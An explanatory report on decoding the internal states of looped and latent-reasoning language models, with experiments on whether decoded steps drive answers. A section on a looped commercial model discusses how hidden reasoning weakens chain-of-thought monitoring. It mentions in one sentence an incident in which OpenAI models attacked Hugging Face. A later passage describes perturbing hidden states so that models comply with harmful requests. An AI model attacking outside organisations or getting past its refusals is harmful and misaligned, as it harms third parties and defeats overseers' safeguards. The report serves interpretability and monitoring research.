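# Does Decoding the Intermediate States of Looped and Latent-Reasoning Models Reveal Real Computation?

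## Looped and latent-reasoning models, and what decoding them could show

Looped models and latent-reasoning models are language models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of written text. A looped model passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds a vector back in as its next input where an ordinary model would write a word. To study what happens between the question and the answer, researchers decode these vectors into words or numbers. The results often look sensible. For example, a product needed to solve an arithmetic problem may appear halfway through the computation. Researchers need separate experiments to determine whether the model computed its answer from that product.

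A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer updates that vector by drawing in information from earlier tokens and then transforming the result. The vector at any point in this process is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix, W, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so the model's prediction at position t is softmax(Whₜ), where hₜ is the final hidden state at that position. The model itself turns vectors into words only at this point, so W is an obvious tool to try on hidden states from other points.

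A written chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes as ordinary tokens before its answer. Each token goes back in at the first layer, and the model continues from it. An ordinary transformer has no other way to send a result from a late layer back to an early one, so a long enough calculation has to pass through text that a person can read. Loops and latent tokens can send results back without turning them into text.

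### Looped models: Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers: two opening layers (the prelude), a core of four layers that the model repeats r times, and two closing layers (the coda). For an input x, the computation runs as follows:

- e = P(x). The opening layers encode the input.
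- s₀ ∼ N(0, σ²I). The starting state is random noise.
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r. Each loop takes the previous state together with the encoded input and returns a new state.
- p = C(sᵣ). The closing layers and the output matrix turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

In training, r varied at random around a mean of 32. At 32 loops the model applies 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers, and the core alone produces 128 hidden states for each token. Each state is a vector of 5,280 numbers that an investigator could try to decode.

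The random start and the repeated input both complicate decoding. Two runs on the same prompt begin from different noise. Geiping and colleagues chose this design because it helps the state settle in the same place wherever it began, but the first few loops can still differ from run to run, so a readout from those loops needs checking against several random starts. The model also receives the encoded input at every loop, which is known as input injection, because an iterative method such as gradient descent needs its data at each step. Without the data, its result would depend only on where it started. Since the numbers in an arithmetic question re-enter the state at every loop, finding a 2 or a 3 in a late state isn't evidence that the model carried it there from earlier loops.

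Ouro, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is simpler. It runs its whole stack of layers again on the output of the previous pass, with no separate opening and closing layers, random start or input injection. The version with 2.6 billion parameters runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. A smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters also uses four loops.

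After each loop, Ouro can produce a prediction through its output matrix, and a small exit gate gives a probability of stopping there. If the gate's values are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the probability of having stopped by loop n, for any loop before the last, is 1 − (1−λ₁)(1−λ₂)…(1−λₙ). With early exit on, the model stops at the first loop where this probability reaches a chosen threshold. Later loops play no part in that token's prediction, so anyone decoding Ouro should record the exit loop. Ouro's training applies the output loss at every loop, while Huginn's applies it only to the last state of each run. This difference affects how readable the earlier states are.

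### Latent tokens: Coconut and CODI

Coconut adds computation by lengthening the sequence rather than by doing more work on each token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built it on GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, a marker token switches the model into latent mode, where the normalised final hidden state at each position becomes the input at the next position without being decoded into a word. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model goes back to generating text. Each latent token requires a full pass through all the layers, and later positions can attend to it just as they would to a word.

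Training starts from written chains of thought and removes them in stages. At stage k, latent tokens replace the first k written steps. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues used two latent tokens per step and ended with six in total. The loss covers only the remaining text, so each latent token is trained to help predict what comes later. As Hao and colleagues point out, the loss does not require the token to encode the step it replaced.

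*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains GPT-2 and LLaMA3.2-1b, also with six latent tokens. The model passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network and a normalisation step before feeding it back in. During training, the same model acts as a teacher, which learns to write out the reasoning and the answer, and as a student, which produces the six latent tokens and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:").

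The loss that Shen and colleagues define for CODI has no term that matches particular latent tokens to particular written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a causal study of both models, describes CODI as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps", which would suggest that it does. If CODI's third latent token turns out to hold the result of the second written step, the model learned that arrangement although it was not directly trained to.

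Both methods improve accuracy. On GSM8K, Coconut reached 34.1%, compared with 16.5% for the same base model trained to answer directly and 42.9% with written reasoning. CODI on GPT-2 reached 43.7%, compared with 44.1% with written reasoning. On LLaMA3.2-1b the gap was wider, 55.6% against 61.6%. These scores are a reason to examine the latent tokens, but many different internal computations could produce them.

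### Three claims that a readout may support

A decoder is any procedure that turns an intermediate state into words, numbers or labels, and its output is a readout. Suppose a model is working out (2×3)+1 and a decoder returns 6 from one of its states. People take readouts of this kind as evidence for three different claims:

1. The value is present in the state. The vector holds enough information to pick out 6.
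2. The model uses the value to reach the answer. If an experimenter changed the 6 in the state to an 8 and left everything else alone, the answer would move from 7 to 9.
3. The model follows the sequence of steps that the readouts suggest. It multiplies 2 by 3 and then adds 1 to the result.

The first claim can hold while the other two fail. Perhaps this sum appeared so often in training that the model's layers map 2, 3 and 1 straight to 7. Or perhaps the model adds 3 and 1 to get 4, then adds another 3. In either case, another part of the network may still write a 6 that no later layer reads, because "2×3" so often comes before a 6 in training text. Changing that 6 to an 8 would leave the answer at 7, and the model would never have added 1 to 6. In the second case, an investigator who searched only for 6 would also miss the 4.

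The model can also use a decoded value without following the sequence of steps that the readouts suggest. It might compute 6 and 7 within the same loop, with the 7 at first in a form that the decoder fails to pick up. If the 6 becomes readable in loop 2 and the 7 only in loop 4, the model appears to multiply and then add two loops later.

Published statements about these models make different claims, and the wording doesn't always show which. Hao and colleagues note that Coconut's latent tokens are not meant to map back to language, though one can still compute softmax(Wh) on them. When they did so for the first latent token in a word problem, the top tokens matched intermediate values of the calculation, which is evidence of presence. Shen and colleagues go much further, writing that decoding CODI makes "its reasoning process transparent", which amounts to the third claim. Zhu and colleagues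 make a claim about use when they say that Ouro's internal updates indicate "greater causal faithfulness" than written reasoning. By contrast, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), an early study of Huginn, found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the model's decoded states but did not rule it out.

One of Coconut's best-known results shows how easily the third claim can be made without enough evidence. Hao and colleagues tested the model on logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories. They cut latent mode short, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In their example, the most probable category after one latent token was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several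 paths open and drops the bad ones. The probabilities show what the model would write if interrupted at that point. But a model could produce a similar shift by scoring each category with a cruder cue and revising the scores with more computation, so further evidence is needed to show that it is searching.

### Decoder artefacts

People can read too much into a correct readout, but a readout can also misrepresent the state itself. A decoder artefact is a pattern in a readout that comes from the decoder, or from how someone applied it, rather than from values the model computes with.

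Decoding arithmetic can easily produce artefacts. Huginn receives the 2 and the 3 again at every loop, so a classifier trained to predict the product from its states may learn to multiply them itself and return 6 even if Huginn never did. Using Huginn's own closing layers as the decoder poses a similar risk, since these two transformer layers can do further work on a state before producing a word. Picking the loop after seeing the readouts can produce an artefact even without these problems, because with 128 core states for each token and only ten digits, a 6 is likely to appear somewhere by chance.

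In a different case, the model writes a 6 into its state but never reads it. The decoder correctly recovers the 6, and the mistake is to infer from its presence that the model uses it.

### Why the question became pressing

Huginn, Ouro, Coconut and CODI are small research models, but in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that such reasoning was one of the few means of reconstructing a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. A model that can work out more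 between written tokens can leave more of that work out of its text, so monitoring it depends more on reading its hidden states.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is the number of operations that must happen one after another before the model emits a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the dispute, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times and so has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. At that depth, Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was not fully reassured, observing in a response quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that the statement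 also fits a model with an adjustable loop count that is set low for now.

Pachocki stated the limit on depth on OpenAI's behalf, but his post does not mention looping. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the report of looping to an anonymous source, and adds that Pachocki did not deny it and that OpenAI answered further questions by referring to his post. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design, which comes close to an admission that OpenAI uses it.

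OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed it to more capable models and not to "architecture changes". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists activation monitoring, which means watching the hidden states directly, among the remedies OpenAI mentioned to reporters.

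Astra's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot decode its states or change one to see what happens to the answer. The evidence on whether decoding works comes almost entirely from open models of about 3.5 billion parameters or fewer, and from small models trained on synthetic tasks.

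## Checking which intermediate states training made readable

The first check on a readout is whether the model's training included the same decoding operation, meaning the same map applied to the same state. An example is the output matrix applied to the state at the end of loop 2. This can be checked from the training objective, without an experiment. If the training loss scored the result, gradient descent pushed that state into a form that the output matrix can decode. If not, the output matrix still returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but training did nothing to make those probabilities meaningful.

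### What four training objectives decode

The simplest objective computes the loss from the last state only, so training a model with eight loops never decodes loops 1 to 7. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped models this way to follow eight-step paths through a graph. They point out that this loss doesn't require any particular sequence of intermediate steps. When they applied the output head after every loop, they found that within a single model the decoded position moved mainly one node per loop on some paths and two on others.

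Ouro's objective puts a loss on every loop. For each token, Zhu and colleagues minimise Σₜ p(t)·ℓ⁽ᵗ⁾ − βH(p), where ℓ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the prediction loss after loop t, p(t) is the exit gate's probability of stopping there, H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities and β weights the entropy. Later loops usually predict better, so without the entropy term the probabilities would concentrate on loop 4 and the losses on earlier loops would have almost no weight. With the entropy term, training decodes the state at the end of all four loops, but never the outputs of the 47 earlier layers within each loop.

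Huginn is an in-between case because its loss applies only to the last state of a run, but that state can come after almost any number of loops. Geiping and colleagues draw the loop count at random with a mean of 32. Most draws fall below the mean, and a few go far above it. By their formula, roughly one run in seven stops within 16 loops and one in a thousand within four. Gradients flow back through only the last eight loops of each run. The loss is computed after Huginn's two closing layers process the state, so training never applied the output matrix directly to a state from the core. Training also never decoded a state from partway through a loop, after the first, second or third of the core's four layers.

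Coconut's loss covers only the text after the latent tokens, so training never applies the output matrix to them. They may still be partly readable because of the first training stage, in which Hao and colleagues use only written reasoning. In that stage, the state at the end of the question has to predict the start of the first reasoning step. Later stages feed a state from almost the same position back in as the first latent token.

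CODI's training never decodes a latent token either, even in the added alignment between student and teacher. But because the teacher is the same model, the output matrix does learn to produce reasoning steps from ordinary text positions. Shen and colleagues remove the last step from the teacher's text, since the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Anyone who searches CODI's latent tokens for that step is therefore looking for something that was missing even from the written reasoning used in training.

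### Readability at Ouro's loop ends and in Huginn's core

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how closely readouts from the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro match its final output. They applied the output matrix to the states at the ends of loops 1, 2 and 3 and found gaps of 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats (natural-log units). These gaps mean that the probabilities differ by factors of about 5.5, 1.65 and 1.1, on a geometric average over tokens. By the end of loop 3, the readout's top token matches the final one 92% of the time.

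The state one layer before the final output gives the clearest sign that training produced this readability. It comes 47 layers after the end of loop 3, yet its gap is 0.8 nats and its top token agrees only 71% of the time. If readability grew just because the model was nearing its answer, this state should have been more readable than the one at the end of loop 3.

Wang and Reid also compared Ouro with Huginn and with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer. On eight chat prompts, they counted how often the top decoded token matched the actual next token, and recorded the probability the readout gave to that token.

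| State given to the output matrix | Top token is the next token | Average probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, end of a loop | 64–71% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Ouro, middle of a loop | 1–7% | not given |
| Huginn, core | 15–25% | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn, after the closing layers | 63% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8–40 | 9% at most | 0.003 at layer 36 |

Huginn's 15 to 25% is best compared with the 63% that its finished output scores. The finished output probably falls short of 100% because the count includes positions inside the prompt, where the model doesn't generate the next token. Huginn's core is much less readable than the ends of Ouro's loops but more readable than the middle of either other model, and its readability stays about the same from the third loop to the last.

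Wang and Reid's explanation is that sampling the loop count acts as weak supervision. Any loop might be the last, so the model does better in training if its state at every loop is already close to one that its closing layers can turn into a prediction. They conclude that a moderately readable state doesn't prove that training applied a loss to it.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the flat profile. Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 loops, and training stopped at loop 16 far more often than at loop 3. If readability came from direct training at each depth, it should rise across the loops. It may stay flat because the same four layers run at every loop and Huginn's states tend to settle, so training at loop 30 also affects the states at loop 5. This comparison can't confirm or rule out the explanation, because it covers only one model of each kind, and Ouro and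 Huginn differ in input injection and training recipe as well as in their losses.

Sampling loop counts during training may also make step-by-step readouts harder, because a model that might run for 12 loops or 50 has no fixed number of loops to spread its steps over. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies small looped models, each trained with one fixed loop count, and finds that the number of steps per loop adapts to that count. It suggests that Huginn's random loop counts and truncated backpropagation may partly explain why earlier work found so little sign of a chain of steps in Huginn's states.

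Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on the objective itself in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*. They trained eight pairs of small looped models to memorise invented biographies. In each pair, they applied the loss only to the last loop of one model and to every loop of the other. They then measured how well a readout recovered facts such as a person's birth city, in bits relative to guessing evenly among the possible values. By the last loop, both models in a pair scored about 8.9 bits. After loop 1, the every-loop models already scored 8.9 through their own output layers, while the last-loop models scored between −94.1 and −1.2.

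A readout with no information would score zero. To score −94, a readout has to give almost all its probability to wrong values. A confident readout therefore doesn't show that the decoder works, because the output matrix can produce confident but wrong readouts from a state that training never decoded.

The every-loop models also had a separate normalisation step for each loop, so the pairs aren't perfectly matched. Massoli and colleagues also ran each configuration once. But the difference appeared in all eight pairs.

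### A supervised exit gives an early answer

When training applies a loss at the end of a loop, the readout there is a real early answer. For example, if Ouro's gate stops the model after loop 2, the readout from loop 2 is the model's output. This readout needs no outside decoder, so the argument over decoder artefacts doesn't apply.

But Ouro's loss compares every loop's output with the same target, the next token of the text. Some other models are trained to match loop 1 to the first step of a solution, loop 2 to the second, and so on. In a typical problem from *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and the model has to name the person three passes after Ben. The loss there compares loop 1 with Max, loop 2 with Eve and loop 3 with Kai. Ouro's loss would compare all three loops with Kai.

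Ouro's readouts fit this expectation. When the model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, its top token is Paris from the end of loop 1, which doesn't show whether it identified France first. For 47+38, Wang and Reid found "eighty" at the loop ends from loop 2, although the full answer settled only in loop 4. They suggest that a partial answer forms early. It could be the tens digit of a column-by-column addition or a rough estimate of the total, but the loop-end readouts don't show which.

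A loss on every loop also leaves parts of the state uncontrolled. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, show this for the length of the state vector. The usual normalisation before the output matrix removes length, so doubling a state changes neither the prediction nor the loss. But in models that don't normalise between loops, the next loop receives the vector at its full length. Sharma and Vu trained models of this kind with 44 million and 129 million parameters and a loss on all four loops. The average length after the last loop reached 39,207 and 56,051. When they let the length affect the output matrix's input, it stayed at 44 and 77.

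The extra length had little effect on predictions. Resetting it to its value after loop 1 raised the prediction loss by at most 0.0005 in the models with normalised readouts, so the experiment doesn't reveal hidden reasoning. It does show that a loop can carry forward a quantity that no supervised readout could detect. Ouro should avoid this particular problem because it normalises between its loops.

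Another limit is that an exit can work even when its loop adds almost nothing to the prediction. In the smaller of these models, every exit worked, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four. An investigator who saw the right token at every exit could easily have described this as the model refining its answer.

### States that training never decoded

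Between two supervised points, only the model's later layers need to read a state. They can use a value such as 6 stored along any direction they have learned to respond to, but the output matrix decodes it as "6" only if that direction raises the score of the token "6". A state can therefore hold a value that the model depends on while the output matrix returns punctuation or a wrong number.

For example, Massoli and colleagues fitted a linear map to translate the loop-1 state of their last-loop models before it reached the same output matrix. Scores that had ranged from −94.1 to −1.2 bits rose to between −0.6 and 5.3 bits. In some of these models, much of the information was present after loop 1, but in a form that the output matrix did not decode correctly.

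Even with the fitted map, none of the last-loop models came near 8.9 bits after loop 1. The every-loop loss seems to have moved the recall of facts to an earlier loop, as well as making existing content readable. Some of the gap may still be a failure to decode, since a linear map can miss content stored in more complicated ways. If the loss did move recall, adding it to every loop produces a different model that reaches the same answers on a different schedule, rather than just making the same model easier to inspect.

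Failing to decode something from an unsupervised state is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Successful decoding can still be informative, as with the orderly paths that Wu and colleagues decoded from loops that were never scored in training, but it needs support from something other than the training objective.

### Training latent positions on written steps: LOTUS

One way to avoid these problems is to train the intermediate states to be readable as reasoning steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) does this with a method called LOTUS. After the question, the model has 150 latent positions in six blocks of 25, one block for each step of a written solution. It processes all the blocks together, then repeats this six more times, each time adding the previous states to the original latent inputs.

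Training then applies two losses. The step loss decodes every latent position through the model's ordinary output matrix and compares the result with the matching token of a reference solution. For example, the third position of block 2 should decode to the third token of step 2. The answer loss scores the answer the model generates from the latent states. At inference, the model generates its answer from these states without decoding them.

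LOTUS passes the first check because its training includes the decoding operation. On the GSM8K test questions, the top decoded token matches the reference token at 70.9% of positions, and the reference token is among the top five at 85.8%. The 3-billion-parameter version answers 70.0% of the questions correctly, while the same base model with written reasoning answers 71.5%. Fan and colleagues call the latent space transparent.

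There are good reasons to think the decoded steps are part of the model's computation. The model reads the same vectors to produce its answer, and adding the step loss raises accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%. The readouts also contain numbers from outside the reference solution. Fan and colleagues took numbers that occur only in a different valid solution to the same problem and found 64.0% of them among the top five tokens in at least one latent position. In one problem with the answer 108, the numbers 24 and 18 from an alternative solution appeared, although neither was in the question, the answer or the reference solution. Training on labels alone wouldn't obviously produce these numbers.

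The step loss alone also fails to make the steps readable. Without the answer loss, the top token matches the reference at only 9.1% of positions. Fan and colleagues think this is because the answer loss ties the blocks together into a coherent solution. The result is still strange, since the step loss trains the same operation the test measures. A problem with that training run could also explain it.

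The argument against treating the decoded steps as real computation starts with the step loss, which only rewards making the labels recoverable. The 70.9% figure shows that this training succeeded on new questions, but not that the model worked through the steps. Training decodes all six blocks at once, after the last pass, so their order reflects the layout of the reference solution rather than the order of the model's computation. The loss would be just as low if the model found the answer first and filled in the steps afterwards.

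The model without the step loss strengthens this objection. It still gets 63.3% of the questions right, although its latent positions match the reference tokens only 9.4% of the time. So the same architecture can solve most of these problems with states that the output matrix can't decode into the reference steps. The step loss doesn't stop the full model from keeping that computation and also encoding the labels.

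The 64.0% figure for alternative solutions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A number counts if it is among the top five tokens at any of the 150 positions, which gives it up to 750 chances to appear, and Fan and colleagues don't report a comparable rate for random numbers. They do report that the alternative numbers receive much more probability than random ones. A stricter control would use numbers produced by combining the question's figures incorrectly, since those are plausible too.

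The strongest reason for caution comes from a variant called LOTUS-aux. During its training, a second language model reads each block and writes out the step, so the main model's output matrix never has to decode the latent states. Accuracy is practically the same, at 69.9%. Reading the steps through the second model recovers 64.5% of the reference tokens, but applying that model's output matrix directly to the latent states recovers only 12.4%. LOTUS and LOTUS-aux thus solve the problems about equally well, but differ almost sixfold in how readable they are through direct projection because their training used different decoders.

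On this evidence, LOTUS has made the labels recoverable. A readout, however accurate, can't show whether it has also made the reasoning legible, because that depends on whether changing a number in one of the blocks would change the answer.

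## Testing whether the intermediate steps affect the answer

Investigators can use a model's training objective to predict whether a state will have a meaningful readout, but not whether the model needed that state to reach its answer. Before interpreting a latent token or a loop, it makes sense to remove or replace it and see whether the answer changes. If the answers stay the same across many problems, the removed or replaced states can't be the reasoning that produced them, even if their readouts look sensible.

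If two latent tokens both hold a 6 that the answer depends on, removing either one may not change the answer, so an investigator should also try removing both together. A changed answer doesn't prove that a state held a particular value, because damaging the state may have disrupted the model in some other way. A stricter test is to replace one value with another and check whether the answer changes as predicted, but this is only useful for states that affect the answer.

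### Stopping latent reasoning early

The simplest version of the test makes the model answer before it has produced all its latent tokens. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this with Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B versions of each. They inserted the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five of the usual six latent tokens and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six.

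They report two measures. The first match is the smallest number of latent tokens that produces the final answer. The stable match is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. If a model's answers after zero to six tokens are 12, 9, 7, 9, 7, 7 and 7, its first match is two and its stable match is four. Both measures compare the model's earlier answers with its own final answer, so they apply whether or not that answer is correct.

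In the PrOntoQA and ProsQA logic puzzles, a model must work out facts about made-up categories, such as whether Max is a "vumpus". The models almost never needed their latent tokens on these puzzles. On average, Coconut reached its stable match after at most 0.1% of its latent tokens, and CODI after at most 4%. Models trained to write out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps.

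GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8K with many more training problems, gave a different result. With GPT-2, the stable match averaged 69% of the latent tokens for Coconut and 54% for CODI, or roughly four and three tokens out of six. With Llama, it averaged 23% for Coconut and 38% for CODI. The standard deviations were above 30 percentage points, so some problems needed every latent token and others needed none. Because an average can't show which problems used the latent tokens, interpreting a particular problem requires running the test on that problem.

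Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced every latent token with the average vector for its position. This keeps what the latent tokens have in common across problems and removes what is specific to one problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8k-Aug it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut on GPT-2, 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI on Llama, but only 5.8 for Coconut on Llama. The latent tokens of Coconut on Llama seem to carry little problem-specific information, even for arithmetic.

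Early stopping gives stronger evidence when the answer stays the same than when it changes. CODI is always trained with six latent tokens, so its answer after two may be wrong just because the situation is unfamiliar. An answer that stays the same with no latent tokens does so despite that unfamiliarity. The same asymmetry applies when average vectors replace the latent tokens. This replacement cuts Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 33.1% to about 7%, well below the 16.8% that GPT-2 reaches when trained to answer directly. Disruption probably causes some of that drop, so the full 26 points can't be attributed to reasoning in the latent tokens.

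### Comparing latent and direct answers after the same training

On ProsQA, Coconut beats a model trained to answer directly by 98.0% to 76.0% on GPT-2, which is surprising if Coconut doesn't need its latent tokens. The gap may arise because Coconut learned from written solutions, which the direct model never saw. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed a method from Cywiński and colleagues and trained each model to answer in three modes: directly, after latent tokens, or after written reasoning. The training loss includes a term for each mode, and special tokens select the mode at test time. All three modes therefore share the same weights and training data.

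| Three-mode model | GSM8k-Aug, direct | GSM8k-Aug, latent | GSM8k-Aug, written | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent | ProsQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

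On ProsQA, the advantage of latent tokens disappears. Coconut on GPT-2 scores 94.2% with or without them, so its lead over the ordinary direct model came from its training rather than the extra computation.

On GSM8k-Aug, latent tokens changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with direct answers. These small changes are hard to compare with the large losses from average vectors because the models are different. Training for three modes also lowered accuracy in the latent mode, from 33.1% to 22.1% for Coconut on GPT-2 and from 56.0% to 33.7% for CODI on Llama. A model that also learns to answer directly may rely less on its latent tokens. The result also varies between training runs. Cywiński and colleagues' version of CODI on Llama scored 36.7% when answering directly and 41.6% with latent tokens.

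The three-mode comparison measures how much latent tokens add when training is equal, but it can't show how much an ordinary Coconut or CODI model depends on them. To measure that, investigators have to test the same model they intend to decode. The conclusion is much firmer on ProsQA, because the two approaches agree and three-mode training lowered the score of Coconut on GPT-2 by less than four points.

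### Does Coconut search breadth-first?

These results bear on Hao and colleagues' claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by breadth-first search, which they based on what the model would write if interrupted in latent mode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut was trained on many mixtures of latent tokens and words, so it is unsurprising that it can continue with a plausible step. If Hao and colleagues had made the model answer at that point instead, they would probably have found that it already had an answer.

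Hao and colleagues also found that the first latent token usually puts most of its probability on one category and some on a second and third, and that the second latent token is more concentrated. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the top category is the model's final answer. The increased concentration would then reflect the rising probability of an answer that was settled from the start, rather than a search narrowing down.

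PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that every puzzle can be solved by repeatedly moving to the next category with the most categories below it. A model could approximate this by counting how often each name occurs in the prompt, without search or logic. They don't show that the models use this shortcut, and they describe it only for PrOntoQA, so it doesn't explain the ProsQA results.

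The best defense of the search account is that a model can perform a computation that isn't necessary for its answer. Early stopping shows that Coconut can answer without latent tokens, but it may still use them when it has them. It might also search while it reads the prompt, since every layer processes every prompt token before latent mode begins. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept both possibilities.

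Other models also show evidence of search. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues worked out how a latent token could hold an average of all the categories reachable in a given number of steps. They then trained a two-layer model from scratch, and its latent tokens resembled reachable categories more than unreachable ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later found breadth-first search in models trained from scratch, but not in pretrained models fine-tuned to use latent tokens. Hao and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a pretrained model in this way.

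The method can therefore produce at least a very small model that searches. But for Coconut on GPT-2, the reply doesn't support the original interpretation. If the search happens while the model reads the prompt, the latent tokens show its result, and the changing probabilities aren't the search in progress. A better test would use puzzles that the model gets right with latent tokens and wrong without them.

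### Perturbing and swapping latent tokens

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) were more critical of Coconut in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, calling its latent tokens placeholders. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, using either written reasoning or Coconut with five latent tokens, then interfered with the reasoning.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make the models comply with harmful requests. They trained a linear classifier to recognise such requests from hidden states, then made the smallest change to a state that would lower the classifier's estimate of harm. GPT-4o judged whether the output changed as intended. Changing the written reasoning worked 50.0% of the time on LLaMA 3 8B and 57.9% on LLaMA 2 7B, while changing the latent tokens worked 5.0% and 0% of the time. The two rates were much closer for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% and 9.6%. For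 Falcon 3 7B, even changing every generated token worked only 9.4% of the time.

Another experiment swapped reasoning between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43% and changed 53–75% of the models' answers. Swapping latent tokens moved accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points and changed 8–23% of the answers.

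The swap is good evidence that these latent tokens carried little that the models needed for MMLU. But the models had learned to use latent tokens on PrOntoQA puzzles, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found them unnecessary. Harmful requests and MMLU questions don't resemble those puzzles. It would therefore be surprising if the latent tokens had become essential for either. Written reasoning from another question can also state a wrong conclusion, which the model may copy. The experiments don't show that latent tokens are placeholders on GSM8K, where replacing them with averages usually lowers accuracy a lot.

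Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions with the options rearranged so that C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they added passages full of information about the correct answer to the training data. The resulting model scored close to 100% when the test passages favoured the right answer, 13% without added passages, and almost 0% when the passages favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without the added passages stayed slightly above 60%.

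This shows that Coconut training doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut, which matters when decoding its "reasoning". It is less clear whether latent tokens encourage shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of answers following the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second epoch, when latent tokens were introduced. But by the end of the second epoch, the model had also seen the biased data twice. Separating the two possible causes would require comparing it with a model that kept written reasoning throughout.

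### Removing one latent step at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B, by setting each of the six latent tokens to zero, one at a time. The model then recomputed everything after that token, and the experiment measured how often the final answer changed. This flip rate reached 10 to 20% or more for several models on GSM8K and mostly stayed below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. It often peaked at a middle position, so the latent tokens don't contribute equally.

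A flip rate of 15% means that 85% of answers stay the same when one latent token is replaced. This is more likely because the latent tokens share or duplicate information than because they hardly matter, since replacing all of them in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 models reduced GSM8k-Aug accuracy by about three-quarters. However, the two experiments used different replacements and partly different models. Flip rates also count wrong answers that become right, so they measure how often answers depend on a token rather than how much accuracy is lost.

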